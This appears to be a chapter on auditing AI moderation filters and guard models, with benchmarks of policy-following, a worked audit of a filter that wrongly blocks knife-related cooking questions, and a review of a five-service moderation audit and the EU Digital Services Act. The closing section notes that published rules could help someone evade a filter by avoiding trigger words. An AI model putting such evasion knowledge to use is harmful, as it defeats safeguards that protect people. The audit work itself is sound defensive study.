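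Such a filter's decisions can depart from its policy, so the policy can't simply be taken as the filter's rule set. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test that applied several policies at once and counted a verdict as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%. This is a strict measure. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but with ten policies and unrelated errors, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these models, and warns that the model's written reasoning may misstate the policy. A rule the filter cites therefore needs testing, like any other reason a guard model gives.

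The policy in the prompt may also differ from the one the operator publishes. ROOST and OpenAI recommend 400 to 600 tokens per policy and advise against words like "generally", so an operator may shorten a long policy and drop its qualifications. Some content may never reach the model. OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what its internal version of the model reviews, so the model doesn't check the rest against the written policy.

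Exceptions seem especially difficult for these filters. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on identifying which rules a conversation violated, using policies with about 21 rules each. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. The figure fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and to 12.9% when the policies also used invented concepts. This measure is strict, because a model that judged each of 21 rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right only 53% of the time. GPT-5.5's successors may also do better. Still, many real policies depend on exceptions, such as "no weapons, except kitchen tools in ordinary use".

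An auditor who can edit the policy can delete a rule to test whether the filter uses it. *LPG* (2026) reports such a test on content that violated a policy. The researchers deleted only the violated rules, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model specialised in following written policies, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so in 82% of cases when it reasoned first. A violation verdict from DynaGuard-8B is therefore weak evidence that it applied the relevant rule.

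### One finding from start to end

Suppose a household-advice assistant's filter policy prohibits help with injuring people and permits questions about the ordinary use of tools. An auditor extracts the rule "if the prompt is about cooking and mentions a knife, block".

The final test set contains 12,000 prompts drawn at random from one month's traffic. The rule covers 60 of them, so its coverage is 0.5%. The filter blocks 57 of those 60, so the rule's precision is 95%. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true precision is at least 87.6%. The filter blocks 240 prompts in total, so this rule accounts for nearly a quarter of its blocks.

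Two labellers find that the policy permits 56 of the 57 blocked prompts. The remaining prompt asks how to attack a brother-in-law with a carving knife.

The auditor then writes 80 pairs of prompts such as "Which knife is best for slicing aubergines?" and "Which tool is best for slicing aubergines?" The filter blocks only the knife version in 70 pairs and only the other version in one, so mentioning a knife raises the block rate by 86 percentage points. The decision changes in three of 80 control pairs that differ only in the vegetable.

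Another 40 pairs keep the knife but replace cooking with a task like cutting carpet, and the filter blocks both versions in 36 of them. Cooking therefore has little effect on the filter's decision, and probably appears in the rule because most people who ask this assistant about knives are cooks. The auditor should mention in the finding that the problem extends to other household tasks, but the 95% precision applies only to cooking, where the auditor measured it.

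The filter allowed three prompts despite the rule, and all three concern butter knives or palette knives. The auditor lists these counterexamples in the report but doesn't change the rule to exclude them, because the final test has already been run.

To estimate how many people the problem affects, the auditor scales up the sample. The assistant receives 300,000 prompts a month, so 56 wrongful blocks in 12,000 prompts correspond to about 1,400 a month. Allowing for sampling error, the range is about 1,100 to 1,800. The operator's logs show that a third of these blocks hit accounts at a catering college, whose students need the answers for their coursework. The finding could then read:

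> In March, the filter blocked 57 of 60 sampled cooking questions that mention a knife. The policy permits 56 of those 57. Paired prompts show that mentioning a knife caused most of these blocks, and that questions about other household tasks have the same problem. Butter knives and palette knives may be exceptions. We estimate that the filter wrongly blocks 1,100 to 1,800 cooking questions a month, a third of them at one catering college.

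The auditor proposes adding harmless questions about knives, labelled "allow", to the training data. Raising the filter's threshold would also reduce the wrongful blocks, but it would let through more prompts on every other topic.

After the operator updates the filter, the auditor tests it again with new cooking questions and new pairs, in case the operator trained it on the old ones. The auditor also sends the old and updated versions the same 100 requests for help hurting someone with a knife, none of which the operator has seen.

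| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking questions that mention a knife: blocked | 57 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Pairs: only the knife version blocked | 70 of 80 | 3 of 80 |
| Requests for help with hurting someone: blocked | 96 of 100 | 88 of 100 |

With 95% confidence, the updated filter blocks at most about 10% of the cooking questions, so the auditor can close the finding. But nine of the harmful requests went from blocked to allowed, and only one went the other way. If the update had made no difference to such requests, a split that uneven would occur about once in 50 tries. The update has probably weakened the filter against real threats, so the auditor opens a new finding. Extracting rules from the updated filter would also be sensible, since the update may have introduced other faults that these three tests don't cover.

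### An audit of five services without rules

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services without extracting any rules. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024, using four data sets of hateful and harmless text. The table shows the results for two of the data sets. Civil Comments contains long comments from news sites, in which the hate is mostly explicit. ToxiGen is largely machine-written, and its hate is mostly implied, without slurs.

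| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

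OpenAI's 33.2% figure is probably a mistake. Half of the ToxiGen examples were hateful, so the service's published accuracy of 70.3% implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

Breaking the results down by group exposed worse failures. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385.

To explain the errors, Hartmann and colleagues first swapped words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones in nearly 35,000 sentences, much as an auditor does with paired prompts. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service. The researchers then ran SHAP on the texts the services had misclassified. Words such as "gay" and "jews" contributed to false alarms, while words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to misses. Two of the researchers also sorted about 2,000 errors by hand. Between 19% and 28% of each service's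 misses were implicit hate.

Rules extracted from these services would have been much worse at finding the misses. Implicit hate often contains no distinctive word that a rule could use as a condition, and a rule set that faithfully allows everything the filter allows doesn't show that some of it is hateful. The audit found the misses because it had correct labels and test sets built around a known weakness.

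Extracted rules might have helped explain why Google's service flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, which the audit left open. The swaps showed no large effect of the words for Muslims, and Hartmann and colleagues suspect that other words in those texts were responsible. A swap tests only the words the auditor thought of, whereas a rule learner searches the whole vocabulary for conditions associated with a block. Rules would also have given the share of texts containing "gay" that each service flags. A SHAP score computed only on errors can't provide that, because it leaves out correctly classified texts that contain the word.

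Some of these services have since changed or are about to close. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists its text-moderation models, probably the ones in the audit, as shut down on October 27, 2025, though the service still runs with a newer model, omni-moderation. Perspective closes after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator on March 15, 2027. Google still documents its service, as does Amazon in AWS's *DetectToxicContent*. Amazon has closed some Comprehend features to new customers, but AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* doesn't list toxicity detection among them. The models behind Google's and Amazon's services may also have changed since 2024, so the published error rates may no longer apply to any of the five services. A finding should state the dates of the tests and, if known, the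 version of the filter.

### Explaining single decisions

Attribution methods such as SHAP estimate how much each word in a text contributed to a classifier's decision. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) applied two such methods to a toxicity classifier they built from RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, using 20,000 comments from Civil Comments. The classifier was 94% accurate on 4,000 test comments, but only 316 of those were toxic, so always answering "not toxic" would have been 92% accurate. It missed 120 of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

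SHAP tended to attribute most of the score to a few words. Integrated Gradients, which adds up how sensitive the score is to each word as the input changes from a neutral baseline to the full text, spread it across more words. Dhara and Sheth conclude that many false alarms come from single triggers, such as swear words or political terms, and that the classifier often misses indirect insults. They based this on selected examples and did not measure whether the highlighted words affected the classifier's decisions, so we can't tell which method is right when the two disagree.

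The suspicion about political terms would make a good candidate rule. An auditor could count how many comments contain such terms, how many of those the classifier flags, and how many of the flagged ones are harmless. Attribution is more useful for an individual complaint because it gives an answer even when no extracted rule covers the text. That answer may be wrong, so it also needs to be tested with paired prompts.

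Sometimes nobody can query the filter. Yadav, Liu and colleagues had only records of which tweets had been censored in five countries for *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025). They trained language models to predict those decisions, the best of which reached an F1 of about 93%, and used SHAP to explain a model's predictions. Mistakes can enter at both steps, because the model may differ from the censors and SHAP may misdescribe the model. Rules fitted directly to the censorship records would avoid the second step, though they would probably match the records less closely.

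### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065) contains several duties that concern automated moderation. They apply to different services.

| Duty | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Give users reasons when restricting their content, including the legal or contractual ground and whether automated means played a part (Article 17) | Hosting services, including online platforms |
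| Publish a moderation report at least once a year, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools (Article 15) | Online intermediaries in general, with an exemption for most small and micro enterprises |
| Pay for an independent audit at least once a year (Article 37) | Platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

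Extracted rules wouldn't fulfil any of these duties on their own. A user whose post is removed must learn which law or term of service it broke, and "your text mentions a knife" doesn't identify either one. The rule could still help the operator notice that it has no valid ground to cite for most of these blocks. Fidelity can't indicate accuracy either, since it is calculated without the correct labels. The yearly audits cover the company's compliance with the Act as a whole. Findings like the one about knives could be evidence in such an audit, for example if the error rate for some group is much higher than the rate the company publishes.

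The duties generally fall on the service that moderates its users' content, not on the company that sells it a classifier. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Google has to give approved researchers access to data under Article 40(4), while Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, does not. The Act applies to a filter on a chatbot's prompts only if the chatbot counts as a covered service, such as a search engine.

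### Publishing the rules

Published rules help users contest wrongful blocks, but they can also help people evade the filter. The catering students could use the knife finding to complain or reword their questions, and someone planning an attack could learn from it to avoid the word "knife". Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this tension but favour more openness, and cite Perspective as a service that disclosed more than most. A reasonable compromise is to publish findings about wrongful blocks promptly and give the operator time to fix misses before publishing the details.
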